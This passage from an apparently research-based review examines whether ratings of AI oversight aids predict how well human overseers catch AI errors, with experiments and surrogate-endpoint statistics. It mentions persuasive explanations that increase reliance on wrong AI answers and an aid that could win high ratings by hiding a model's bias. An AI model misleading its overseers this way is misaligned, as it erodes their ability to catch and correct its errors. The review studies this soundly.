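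Overseers' beliefs about the AI also affect how many errors they catch. In the same study, the reviewing model could look up source figures to check a draft. When it was correctly told that 30% of drafts were faulty, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure got through. When it was told that 3% were faulty, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and wrong figures got through in 9 of the 40. Warning participants to expect errors could therefore make an aid look much better than it would with overseers who trust the AI. This result comes from one model with the costs of checking written into its prompt, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

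These problems are reasons to run better experiments, but they don't make ratings more valid. Raters, too, may find planted errors easier to notice. Still, because of these problems, an experiment isn't automatically right when ratings disagree with it.

### When participants know things the AI does not

Experiments also need tasks with known answers. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) makes this a condition for judging how well people decide. But overseers will most need help with work that nobody can easily check.

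In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues proposed getting around this by using questions that specialists can answer but that neither the participants nor the AI can reliably answer alone. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about exam questions on many subjects (the MMLU test) and about long stories they had too little time to read. On both tasks, they did substantially better than the AI alone and better than they did without it. This looked like evidence that people can get good answers from an AI by questioning it.

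Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a less encouraging pattern, in which participants who answered the exam questions correctly had sent fewer messages than those who got them wrong (4.5 on average, against 5.6). The gap was larger in a replication (3.6 against 5.8). Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the AI's.

A person and an AI can score higher together than either would alone, even if the person never checks the AI's answers. Suppose the AI is right on 60% of four-option questions, and the person knows the answers to 30%. The person would score about 48% alone by guessing the rest. If they answer what they know and accept the AI's answer elsewhere, and the AI is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't, they score 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72%. If the AI instead gets right every question the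 person knows, the two together score no higher than the AI alone.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened, since harder questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. It also found no such pattern for the stories, where participants could not have known the answers beforehand. Still, it shows that outscoring both the person alone and the AI alone doesn't establish that anyone detected the AI's errors.

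### Two experiments on confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know much about. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two options, and the AI chose the right one 75% of the time.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, then discussed them with GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both options. Accuracy rose from 55% unaided to 71% after the conversations, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting every AI answer. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, while the others scored 69%, significantly worse than the AI alone. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though in an exploratory analysis, participants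 who read them did better on questions the AI got wrong.

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. The 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received an oversight aid, a list of questions GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI answer and online research | 53 on average | 74% |
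| The same, plus suggested research questions | 53 on average | 73% |
| Online research only | 10 | 73% |

The aid was assigned at random, so the first two groups were only roughly equal in size. Overall, the difference between their scores was not significant. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the aid scored slightly but significantly lower, at 72% against 74%. The gap disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who earned a bonus for each right answer. The group with no AI was too small for a firm comparison, but two of its ten members scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers.

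Participants in both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after looking for evidence, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers had hoped that looking for evidence would instead correct the AI's mistakes. Many participants treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support for the AI. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes.

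The suggested questions also show how a rating could mislead. In the 2026 version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that experts reviewed the six suggestions for each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. Every list contained at least one suggestion that seemed likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer, so all 12 lists would have passed a rubric that required only one useful lead. A stricter rubric might have revealed a problem, because the experts approved only 39% of the suggestions overall. One participant praised the suggestions as useful while growing more confident in a wrong answer.

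The experiment had enough participants for its results to make a large average benefit on these questions unlikely. But everyone saw the same AI errors, and there were only 12, so the results are much weaker evidence about other kinds of errors. Recchia and colleagues caution that results might be better with experts, easier questions or stronger methods.

### What a performance measure must include

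An experiment needs the right comparisons before it can serve as the standard for judging ratings. Besides an unaided group, researchers need the score that overseers would get by always accepting the AI's answer, or by following whichever fixed rule leads to the smallest losses. A dummy aid is also worth including. In the hotel review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for highlighting the words that influenced the AI's answer. Much of the benefit may have depended little on which words were highlighted.

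Researchers should count missed errors and false alarms separately and state how serious each kind of mistake is. The experiment also needs many different errors, preferably naturally occurring ones, and overseers who resemble the eventual users in their knowledge and their trust in the AI.

Confidence needs its own measure, separate from accuracy and time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that set out a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. The time saved is a benefit, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it makes people check less in future.

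Finally, researchers should report the range of effects that fits their data. In the previous section's example of a three-point improvement, the experiment with 200 judgements per version has a 95% margin of error of almost nine points either way. A non-significant result from that experiment would be no reason to distrust ratings that favoured the new version.

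## The case for ratings that have been checked against performance

A team that can't run an experiment on every version of an aid might still run a few, and could use them to check how well its quality ratings predict measured usefulness. On this intermediate view, a rating is a surrogate for measured usefulness, and developers may rely on it where a validation study supports doing so.

Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, because the outcomes that matter to patients can take years to appear. In one type of early breast cancer, it takes about 13 years for a fifth of patients to die, but only about 6 for a fifth to relapse or die. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) estimate that counting relapses as well as deaths could halve the wait for a trial's results.

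### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard for surrogates in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision-making*, he required a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate to also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. For oversight, this means that overseers should perform equally well with two aids that get equal ratings, and differently with two aids whose ratings really differ.

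In practice, researchers check four conditions, as *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* did for a multiple sclerosis drug. Each condition has an equivalent for oversight aids.

| In a drug trial | In a comparison of two aids |
|---|---|
| The treatment improves the outcome | Overseers are more accurate with one aid than with the other |
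| The treatment improves the surrogate | That aid also gets higher ratings |
| The surrogate and the outcome correlate | Overseers do better on cases whose explanations have higher ratings |
| After adjustment for the surrogate, the treatment has no further effect on the outcome | Among explanations with the same rating, overseers do equally well whichever aid wrote them |

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the rating has to capture everything about an aid that affects overseers' decisions. If an aid's confident tone makes overseers less careful, for example, raters must mark the aid down by the right amount.

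It is also hard to test. A small study may find no remaining difference between the aids because it has too few cases. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as a main reason single trials could rarely settle the matter. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, add that other factors may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, even in a randomized trial. For oversight aids, case difficulty is an obvious one. Suppose one aid explains hard and easy cases equally well, while another explains hard cases less well. The first aid's top-rated explanations will include more hard cases, so overseers may do worse with them even though the aid did no harm.

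### Why agreement on cases is not enough

Statisticians later distinguished two kinds of surrogacy that are easy to confuse in a single trial. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do better on the surrogate also tend to do better on the outcome, while trial-level surrogacy means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome. These correspond to item-level and method-level correlation, except that trial-level surrogacy compares gains over a control group instead of raw averages.

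A surrogate can predict which patients will do better without showing which treatment is better. Drug treatment before breast cancer surgery sometimes leaves no detectable tumour. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this response had a 56% lower rate of relapse or death than those without it. But a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse and death.

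Buyse and colleagues explain how this can happen, and their explanations could all apply to oversight aids:

- A treatment may affect survival in ways that bypass the surrogate, as when a drug shrinks tumours but is also toxic. Likewise, a long explanation may deserve its high rating but leave reviewers with no time to look at the evidence.
- Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures, just as easy cases tend to get both good explanations and correct decisions.
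- Doctors may change the treatment after seeing the surrogate, for example by giving stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain. Reviewers could similarly check an answer more carefully when its explanation looks poor, in which case an aid with bad ratings would do less harm than expected.

Time to relapse or death was a better surrogate for survival in HER2-positive breast cancer. Its correlation with survival was 0.90 across patients, and treatment effects on it explained 85% of the variation in treatment effects on survival.

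Weir and Taylor describe a ranking of the evidence for a surrogate, which also works for ratings.

| Level | Evidence for a medical surrogate | Equivalent for a rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (weakest) | The link is biologically plausible | Experts think the rubric covers what overseers need |
| 2 | Patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes | Overseers do better on cases with higher-rated explanations |
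| 1 (strongest) | Across many randomized trials, treatments that improve the surrogate improve the outcome | Across several randomized experiments, aids that raise ratings raise accuracy |

By this standard, even a careful expert rubric has only the weakest kind of support until someone compares its scores with performance.

The strongest level can still leave a lot of doubt. Germany's agency for assessing treatments, IQWiG, considers a surrogate highly reliable only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85. The successful breast cancer surrogate would narrowly miss this, at about 0.82. Other authorities are less strict. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug authorizations based on surrogates, which found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them.

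A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain on the surrogate that lets researchers predict some gain on the outcome. For an oversight aid, ratings might have to rise by at least 0.6 points out of 5 before developers can expect any improvement in accuracy.

### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can also improve a surrogate that correlates with good outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give the example of a drug against ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart problems, and the drug was approved because it reduced arrhythmias. Later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

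The same could happen with ratings, as in this invented example.

| | Old aid | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations with a high rating | 50% | 80% |
| Reviewers' accuracy where the rating is high | 85% | 75% |
| Reviewers' accuracy where the rating is low | 65% | 55% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 71% |

With either aid, reviewers are 20 percentage points more accurate when the rating is high, and the new aid gets far more high ratings. A developer who knew only the old aid's results would expect accuracy with the new one to be 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 65 = 81%. It is actually 71%, four points lower than with the old aid. This could happen if, for instance, the new aid is more persuasive, so that reviewers accept more wrong answers whether the rating is high or low.

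The paradox can also arise when the gains and the harm occur in different cases. An aid's explanations might improve mainly in cases that reviewers already judged correctly, which would raise its ratings, while the aid makes errors harder to spot in other cases.

No correlation within a single aid can rule this out. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues cite the statistician Tyler VanderWeele's conclusion that the best way to assess the risk is to compare effects across several trials. They also show that when the effects are small, some risk remains even if they correlate strongly. This matters for oversight aids, which often change accuracy by only a few points.

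### Correcting ratings with a few measurements

Developers don't have to assume that ratings mean the same thing for a new aid. They can measure performance on a random sample of cases and use it to correct the ratings on all the others. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference, and Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, set out the basic version. Applied to an oversight aid, it has four steps:

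1. Use earlier data to turn each rating into a prediction of how likely an overseer is to judge that case correctly.
2. Average the predictions over all the cases.
3. Have overseers use the aid on a random sample of the cases, and calculate the average difference between their results and the predictions.
4. Add this difference to the average from step 2.

Suppose that the predictions average 0.80 over 2,000 cases. On 200 randomly chosen cases, they average 0.81, but overseers are right only 73% of the time. The corrected estimate is

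0.80 + (0.73 − 0.81) = 0.72.

The ratings were eight points too high. The estimate is slightly below the measured 0.73 because the predictions were a little higher in the sample than overall, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than average.

The method's estimates are correct on average, however biased the ratings are, because the same bias enters both averages of the predictions and cancels out. This holds only if the sample is random and developers don't use it to improve the ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even adjusting a judge's prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes its errors seem smaller than they are. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions also assume researchers don't choose cases in response to earlier results.

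Measuring an aid's usefulness also requires knowing how accurate overseers are without one. Ratings can't provide that figure, because there is no aid to rate. If unaided overseers were right 67% of the time, the aid in the example would raise their accuracy by about five percentage points. Developers could reuse the unaided figure for later aids if the cases and overseers stayed the same.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people can need correcting. Arawjo simulated comparisons with no real difference to find. For ratings on a scale of a few points, biased judges produced false positives most often when their agreement with human raters was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". This is probably because a precise judge adds little random error, so even a small bias towards one side looks like a significant difference. The corrected tests kept false positives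 near the intended 5%.

### How many measurements ratings can save

The savings depend on ρ, the correlation between the predictions and the measured results across cases. With unlimited ratings, n measurements become as informative as

n / (1 − ρ²)

measurements without ratings. With a limited number of rated cases N, the formula that Arawjo uses replaces ρ² with ρ²(1 − n/N). For 200 measurements, the results are:

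| Correlation ρ | Effective measurements, 2,000 rated cases | Effective measurements, unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 211 | 212 |
| 0.5 | 258 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 358 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 738 | 1,053 |

A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives the same precision as taking a third more measurements, and 0.7 the same as taking about twice as many. The lowest value, 0.24, is the correlation Diks and colleagues found between rubric scores and verified success, and it would save almost no measurements. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45). These figures assume that researchers give the ratings the best possible weight. If they give weak ratings full weight, as in the simple version above, the estimate can be less precise than one from the measurements alone.

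In the previous section, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% took about 1,250 judgements per group. With unlimited ratings, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce this to about 940, and 0.7 to about 640. That is a useful reduction, but the experiment would still need more than a thousand judgements in total.

Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can beat the limit if the ratings and the results are both either right or wrong, and researchers sample cases at random and treat the judge as a black box. They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the true results at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, ratings can at most double the value of the measurements.

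A judge of an oversight aid has to predict whether an overseer will decide correctly. Suppose overseers are right on 800 of 1,000 cases. A judge that always predicted success would be right 80% of the time but provide no information. A judge that predicted failure for all 200 failures and for 200 of the successes would also be right 80% of the time. It would be much more informative, but its ρ² would be only 0.375, enough to make 200 measurements as informative as 320. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many measurements a judge can save.

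The theorem doesn't apply if predicting success is easier than achieving it. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the overseers could reduce the number of measurements needed by up to three quarters. In an experiment with known answers, developers could show them to the judge, which might help it recognize explanations that would mislead someone who doesn't know the answer.

Dorner and colleagues found few such gains in practice. They calculated the best possible saving for language models judging other models on the MMLU exam questions and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong scores, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often well below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts consistently increased the saving, but it stayed below two when the evaluated model was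 stronger than the judge.

### When a model can replace human raters

If people's ratings have been validated, developers may want a model to take over the rating. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether it can. At least three people and the model rate the same 50 to 100 items. The researchers then set one person aside and check, for each item, whether the model's rating or that person's is closer to the other people's ratings, crediting both if they tie. They repeat this for each person.

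The model gets an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the raters are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. Suppose the model comes at least as close as an expert on 75% of items, and the expert comes at least as close as the model on 80%. With the allowance for experts, the model's 75% has to beat only 80 − 20 = 60%, and the model wins against that expert if the difference is statistically significant. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the raters. A later version, *AltRA-Test* (2026), works when different people have rated different items, and often needs only about 100 items.

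Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on eight of them. The results often depended on what the raters were assessing. With images of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on colour but struggled with shape. With summaries, most passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A developer should therefore test each rubric item separately, since a model might be a good judge of clarity but a poor judge of whether an explanation leaves out a serious doubt.

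A model that passes the test rates much as people do, but its ratings may still be a poor guide to performance. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test gives the majority's answer, or the average rating on a numerical scale. If most people overrate confident explanations, so will the ideal judge. They also describe a version of the test that treats a single expert's labels as correct. Developers could replace those labels with overseers' measured results and test whether the model predicts the results better than a human rater does.

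### How far a validation carries

Ratings save far more work if developers can validate them against performance once and then stop measuring performance. But the link between the two may not hold for a new aid. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, suggest checking it with an audit of about 50 to 200 measured cases for each new system or period. If the average error in predicted performance differs significantly from zero, developers should refit the link or stop using the ratings to estimate performance.

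They tried this on five chatbot set-ups that answered 4,961 prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5's scores as the outcome to predict. The link between the two sets of scores, fitted on one set-up, held for three others. It failed for a set-up they had told to be unhelpful, where the predictions were too high by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, though that set-up still came last. The raw judge scores ranked about 91% of pairs correctly, against 94% after correction, so developers who only need a ranking may gain little from correcting them. Correction helped much more with estimating how good each set-up was, since the 95% confidence intervals from raw scores never contained the true value in 50 runs. But no person used the answers for anything, so the experiment tests the method but does not show that ratings predict human performance.

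An audit of this size can catch only large failures. In the surrogate paradox example above, the prediction for the new aid was ten points too high. An audit of 200 cases would detect that error about nine times in ten, and an audit of 50 cases would detect it about one time in three. Detecting a three-point error would take roughly 1,500 cases, about as many as an experiment would need. A passed audit therefore can't confirm that a new aid is slightly better than the old one.

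The average can also hide errors that cancel out, as Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge. For oversight, the worst case is a rating that is too low where the AI is right and too high where it is wrong. Developers can check the AI's wrong answers separately, but if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, a sample of 200 contains only 40 of them, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

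A medical surrogate can stop predicting the outcome it stands for when the available treatments change. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the disease progressed was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with a trial-level R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to new drugs that patients could take after their disease had progressed. Similarly, ratings of an explanation may predict accuracy well when reviewers rely on the explanation alone, but much less well once they can run the code or search for sources themselves.

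A team should therefore repeat the validation when any of these things change:

- **The aid.** A rating validated on short explanations may not work for long critiques or monitor reports.
- **The task or the AI.** A more capable AI may make fewer mistakes, but ones that are harder to see.
- **The overseers.** New staff may rely on aids differently, and so may the same people with practice, like the participants in the DeepMind fact-checking experiment.
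- **The rating.** A new rubric, prompt or judge model produces a different surrogate, even if the scale is the same.
- **The use of the rating.** Once developers train an aid to score well, the old link may no longer hold.

Each full validation takes many judgements, because trial-level evidence requires measuring performance with several aids. At 1,250 judgements per aid, ten aids would take 12,500, and ten data points still give only a rough estimate of a correlation. That effort makes sense for a team that will go on to compare dozens of similar aids for the same reviewers. A team choosing between two or three aids would do better to measure those directly and use ratings to make the estimates more precise.

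## Explanations shown to people: ratings compared with decisions

Before collecting its own data, a team can look at published experiments in which people rated an AI's explanations and also made decisions with them. Few exist, and most compare only two or three aids. In some, people performed better with the aid they rated more highly, but in others they preferred an aid that led them to miss more of the AI's errors.

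### A test with plates of food

The clearest conflict comes from Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*. They suspected that two shortcuts were misleading researchers: asking users which explanations they liked or trusted, and replacing the real decision with an artificial task, such as predicting what the AI would say.

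Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a given percentage of the nutrients on each plate. The researchers simulated an AI that recommended the right answer 75% of the time and explained it in one of two ways:

- An *inductive* explanation showed photographs of four other meals that the AI considered similar. Participants had to work out for themselves what this implied about the meal in question.
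- A *deductive* explanation listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized and that supported its answer.

Either type of explanation could expose a mistake. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the plate with the four examples could see that they showed a different food. In another, the AI listed avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

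The researchers excluded people who failed simple questions, such as what colour the sky is, which left 102 participants. Of these, 18 worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations. Everyone in the last group used both types of explanation, one in each half of the session, and then compared them.

| 65 participants who saw explanations | Example photographs (inductive) | Ingredient lists (deductive) |
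|---|---|---|
| Preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this type more | 35% | 65% |
| Found this type more helpful | 32% | 68% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the ingredient lists, but they missed 52% of the AI's errors with them, compared with 37% with the photographs. When the AI was right, the two types of explanation led to similar accuracy. Because it was right on three quarters of the meals, overall accuracy works out at about 74% with photographs and 73% with lists, and the difference was not significant. Someone who found no difference in overall accuracy and chose by preference instead would have picked the lists, with which people missed more errors.

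Applying the formulas from signal detection theory to the averages in the table gives a sensitivity (d′) of 1.10 with photographs and 0.83 with lists, and a criterion (c) of 0.22 with photographs and 0.46 with lists. So with photographs, participants were better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and more willing to reject a recommendation.

In the same experiment, ratings were a better guide to the simpler question of whether to give people explanations at all, though they were not higher for the type of explanation that helped people catch errors. On five-point scales, participants who saw explanations trusted the AI more than those who saw only its recommendations (3.56 against 3.17) and found it more helpful (3.78 against 3.26). They were also more accurate (74% against 68%).

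### Why the preference reversed

Buçinca and colleagues also ran the artificial version of the task with 183 other participants, who saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's decision. Their preferences were the opposite of those in the real task. 62% said they would rather use the AI with example photographs, and 58% trusted it more. They predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both types of explanation (64% correct), so their performance did not predict the difference in the real task either.

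The researchers attribute the reversal to people's tendency to avoid hard thinking when they can. Participants in the artificial task had to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, so they favoured the type that took less effort. When asked which AI had required more thinking, 61% chose the one with ingredient lists. In the real task, people could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect that many did so when a list looked like too much work to check. They add that explanations that take some thought may also make the AI seem more competent.

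In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people did the real task in a laboratory while thinking aloud, which forces them to pay attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the artificial task, and ten found the photographs easier to understand. One participant who liked the lists reasoned that if the AI could recognize a steak, it probably knew more about the fat in steak than they did. That is a reason to trust the AI, but recognizing a steak is no evidence that it judged the fat content correctly.

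The account is plausible but untested. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the artificial task, so they have no direct evidence that participants in the real task found the lists demanding or skipped them. The follow-up was also too small to be conclusive, and most of its participants were graduate students.

### What one pair of explanations can show

The experiment shows that people can prefer the aid that is worse for catching errors. It can't show how often they do, because it compared only two aids, and ratings unrelated to performance would still rank two aids correctly half the time.

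The figures are also less precise than they look. Each participant saw only about three wrong recommendations with each type of explanation, so the 48% and 63% are each based on roughly 195 judgements. The 63% who preferred the lists were about 41 of 65 people, a result that is only just statistically significant. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so those results are unlikely to be due to chance.

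The two types of explanation differed in several ways at once. One used pictures and required a comparison, while the other used words and required some knowledge of food. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences made errors easier to catch, so it gives developers little help predicting which other explanations people will overrate.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared five methods of explaining a model's output, on both text and tables of data. In one kind of test, people used explanations to learn how the model behaved and then predicted its output on new inputs. In the other, they predicted how its output would change when the researchers altered an input. Few of the methods clearly improved these predictions, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped.

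This result is less decisive than it sounds, for two reasons. If most explanations make little difference, there is little variation in usefulness for ratings to pick up. The outcome was also how well people could predict the model, which is the sort of artificial task that Buçinca and colleagues warn about. Even so, anticipating how a model will behave is part of overseeing it, and people's own sense of whether an explanation had helped was a poor guide to whether it had. (Researchers have found a similar gap when language models read the explanations.)

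People can also trust a model far more than its behavior warrants. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted the same biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias than when truthful ones revealed it. An oversight aid that earned high ratings by hiding a model's bias would be worse than having no aid.

### Newer experiments that leave out the ratings

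The DeepMind fact-checking study could have been a much better test because it compared nine forms of assistance instead of two. Jain and colleagues collected helpfulness ratings, but the paper reports no results for them, so it shows only how the aids affected decisions.

As in the food experiment, the aids differed most where the AI was wrong. When the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, participants who saw it along with the evidence and reasoning were right only about 45% of the time, a figure inferred from their overall accuracy of 69.8%. Unaided participants and those who saw only search results and evidence were right on more than 60% of the same sentences.

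When the fact-checker's verdict was wrong, showing it alone did no significant harm, but showing it with the fact-checker's confidence did. Another group saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. These participants did not over-rely on either argument, but they did not benefit from them, and their overall accuracy of 64.9% was the lowest of any group. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text.

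The most complete display, which combined evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, became harmful as participants gained experience. In a later round, practised participants were right 74.1% of the time without help and 70.0% with this display. If they still rated it as helpful, their ratings would have been misleading. The unpublished ratings could show whether they did, and whether people rated the assistance lower on the sentences where it misled them.

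Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive an explanation was while keeping the AI's prediction the same. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or if a person earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three quarters of them also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, moderately persuasive, or in the style of propaganda with logical fallacies.

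None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy, but the neutral ones made people follow the AI significantly more often than the prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggests that accuracy didn't improve because the extra reliance came largely from cases in which the AI was wrong. The explanations seem to have made people less discerning. The propaganda did not increase reliance further, but people took longer to decide after reading it.

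Marusich and colleagues also asked participants to rate how usable and persuasive the explanations were, but again the paper doesn't report the answers, so it can't show whether people rated the explanations highly while gaining nothing from them. It does show that a rubric rewarding persuasive writing would measure something that didn't improve accuracy in these tasks. Developers who want explanations to improve decisions can instead use the decisions readers reach as the training signal.

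An earlier study by Martens and colleagues, which Marusich and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence of a gap. About nine in ten users found explanations written as stories more convincing than the technical output they were based on. The stories also tended to improve users' understanding of the model's reasoning, but they did not change how often users agreed with the model. Because agreement is different from accuracy, this doesn't prove that the stories were useless, but it does show that explanations can become much more convincing, and even better understood, with no visible effect on what people decide.

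### When the better aid got higher ratings

In a study of spoken alerts, the aid that worked better also received higher ratings. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people monitor four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 changing numbers, such as battery level and altitude, and participants had to click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. A briefing beforehand told participants about some of the problems to come, and a voice assistant announced problems as they happened.

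One group had a standard assistant that described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. After that it could only beep. The other group had an assistant that shortened its alerts when the briefing should have let people fill in the rest, for example by announcing "battery low" without naming the drone. It used the time it saved to mention problems that the briefing had left out.

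| | Standard assistant | Assistant with shortened alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems detected | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Scenes in which participants rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

Both differences were statistically significant. Participants with the shortened alerts were also better at telling real problems from normal readings, rather than just clicking more often. They never saw a score or learned how many problems they had missed, yet their ratings matched their performance. Ratings of the standard assistant fell over the 20 scenes while ratings of the other stayed level, so participants may have gradually noticed how much the standard one left out.

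In a final questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers about the assistant's competence, their trust in it, and how demanding the task was. Their answers clearly differed on only one of the ten items, which asked whether the assistant had told them what they needed to know. A developer who had asked only about trust would have had no reason to prefer either assistant. Like the food experiment, the study has the basic weakness of comparing only one pair of aids.

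### Users who gained more and gave higher ratings

The results of another study often seem to support ratings, but they come from comparing users rather than aids. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online project in which the public helps with Alzheimer's research. Volunteers watch short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. They judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Their average accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

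Users whose accuracy improved rated the AI as significantly more helpful than those whose accuracy fell. They were also more satisfied with it and more inclined to think it had made them better at catching stalls. This suggests that people can partly tell whether an aid is helping them, even without seeing the correct answers.

Another possible explanation is that high ratings led to better performance, not the other way round. People who think well of an AI are more likely to follow it, and following an AI that is right 75% of the time will help anyone who is usually less accurate than that. Of the 30 users who improved and completed the survey, 16 rated the AI's performance above their own, compared with 1 of the 11 who got worse. If the AI had been less accurate than its users, the same trust would have made their performance worse.

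The researchers also compared aids by giving each user one of three versions of the AI. All three were equally accurate but made different kinds of error.

| Version of the AI | Users' accuracy alone | Users' accuracy with the AI | Average rating of the AI's performance (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of both errors | 66% | 72% | 3.35 |
| Missed more stalls | 66% | 72% | 3.31 |
| Raised more false alarms about stalls | 68% | 77% | 3.29 |

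The ratings were almost identical, although accuracy was highest with the version that raised more false alarms. Accuracy did not differ significantly between versions across all users, but it did among the 33 with middling skill. Their accuracy rose by ten points with the version that raised more false alarms and by four with each of the others. Inkpen and colleagues think this version helped because the volunteers were already good at recognizing flowing blood, so they could reject its false alarms and benefit from the stalls it pointed out.

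Most users did not notice how the versions differed. Of the 33 who answered a question about errors after using one of the two unbalanced versions, only 9 correctly identified the kind of mistake it made more often. Users who can't tell which kind of error an AI makes are unlikely to rate it higher for making the less harmful kind. So ratings were related to gains across individual users, but they would not have helped anyone choose between the three versions. The groups were small, however, and the study could easily have missed a modest difference in ratings.

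### Better work with a less popular tool

People can also underrate an aid that helps them. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so the faces could be blurred for privacy. One missed face can reveal someone's identity, so annotators had to check every frame. One group worked by hand. A second group corrected boxes from a "restrained" AI, which marked only the faces it was confident about. A third corrected boxes from a "zealous" AI, which marked many more possible faces and so made more false detections.

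| | By hand | With restrained AI | With zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per 30-second video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Quality of the finished boxes (F1 score) | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |

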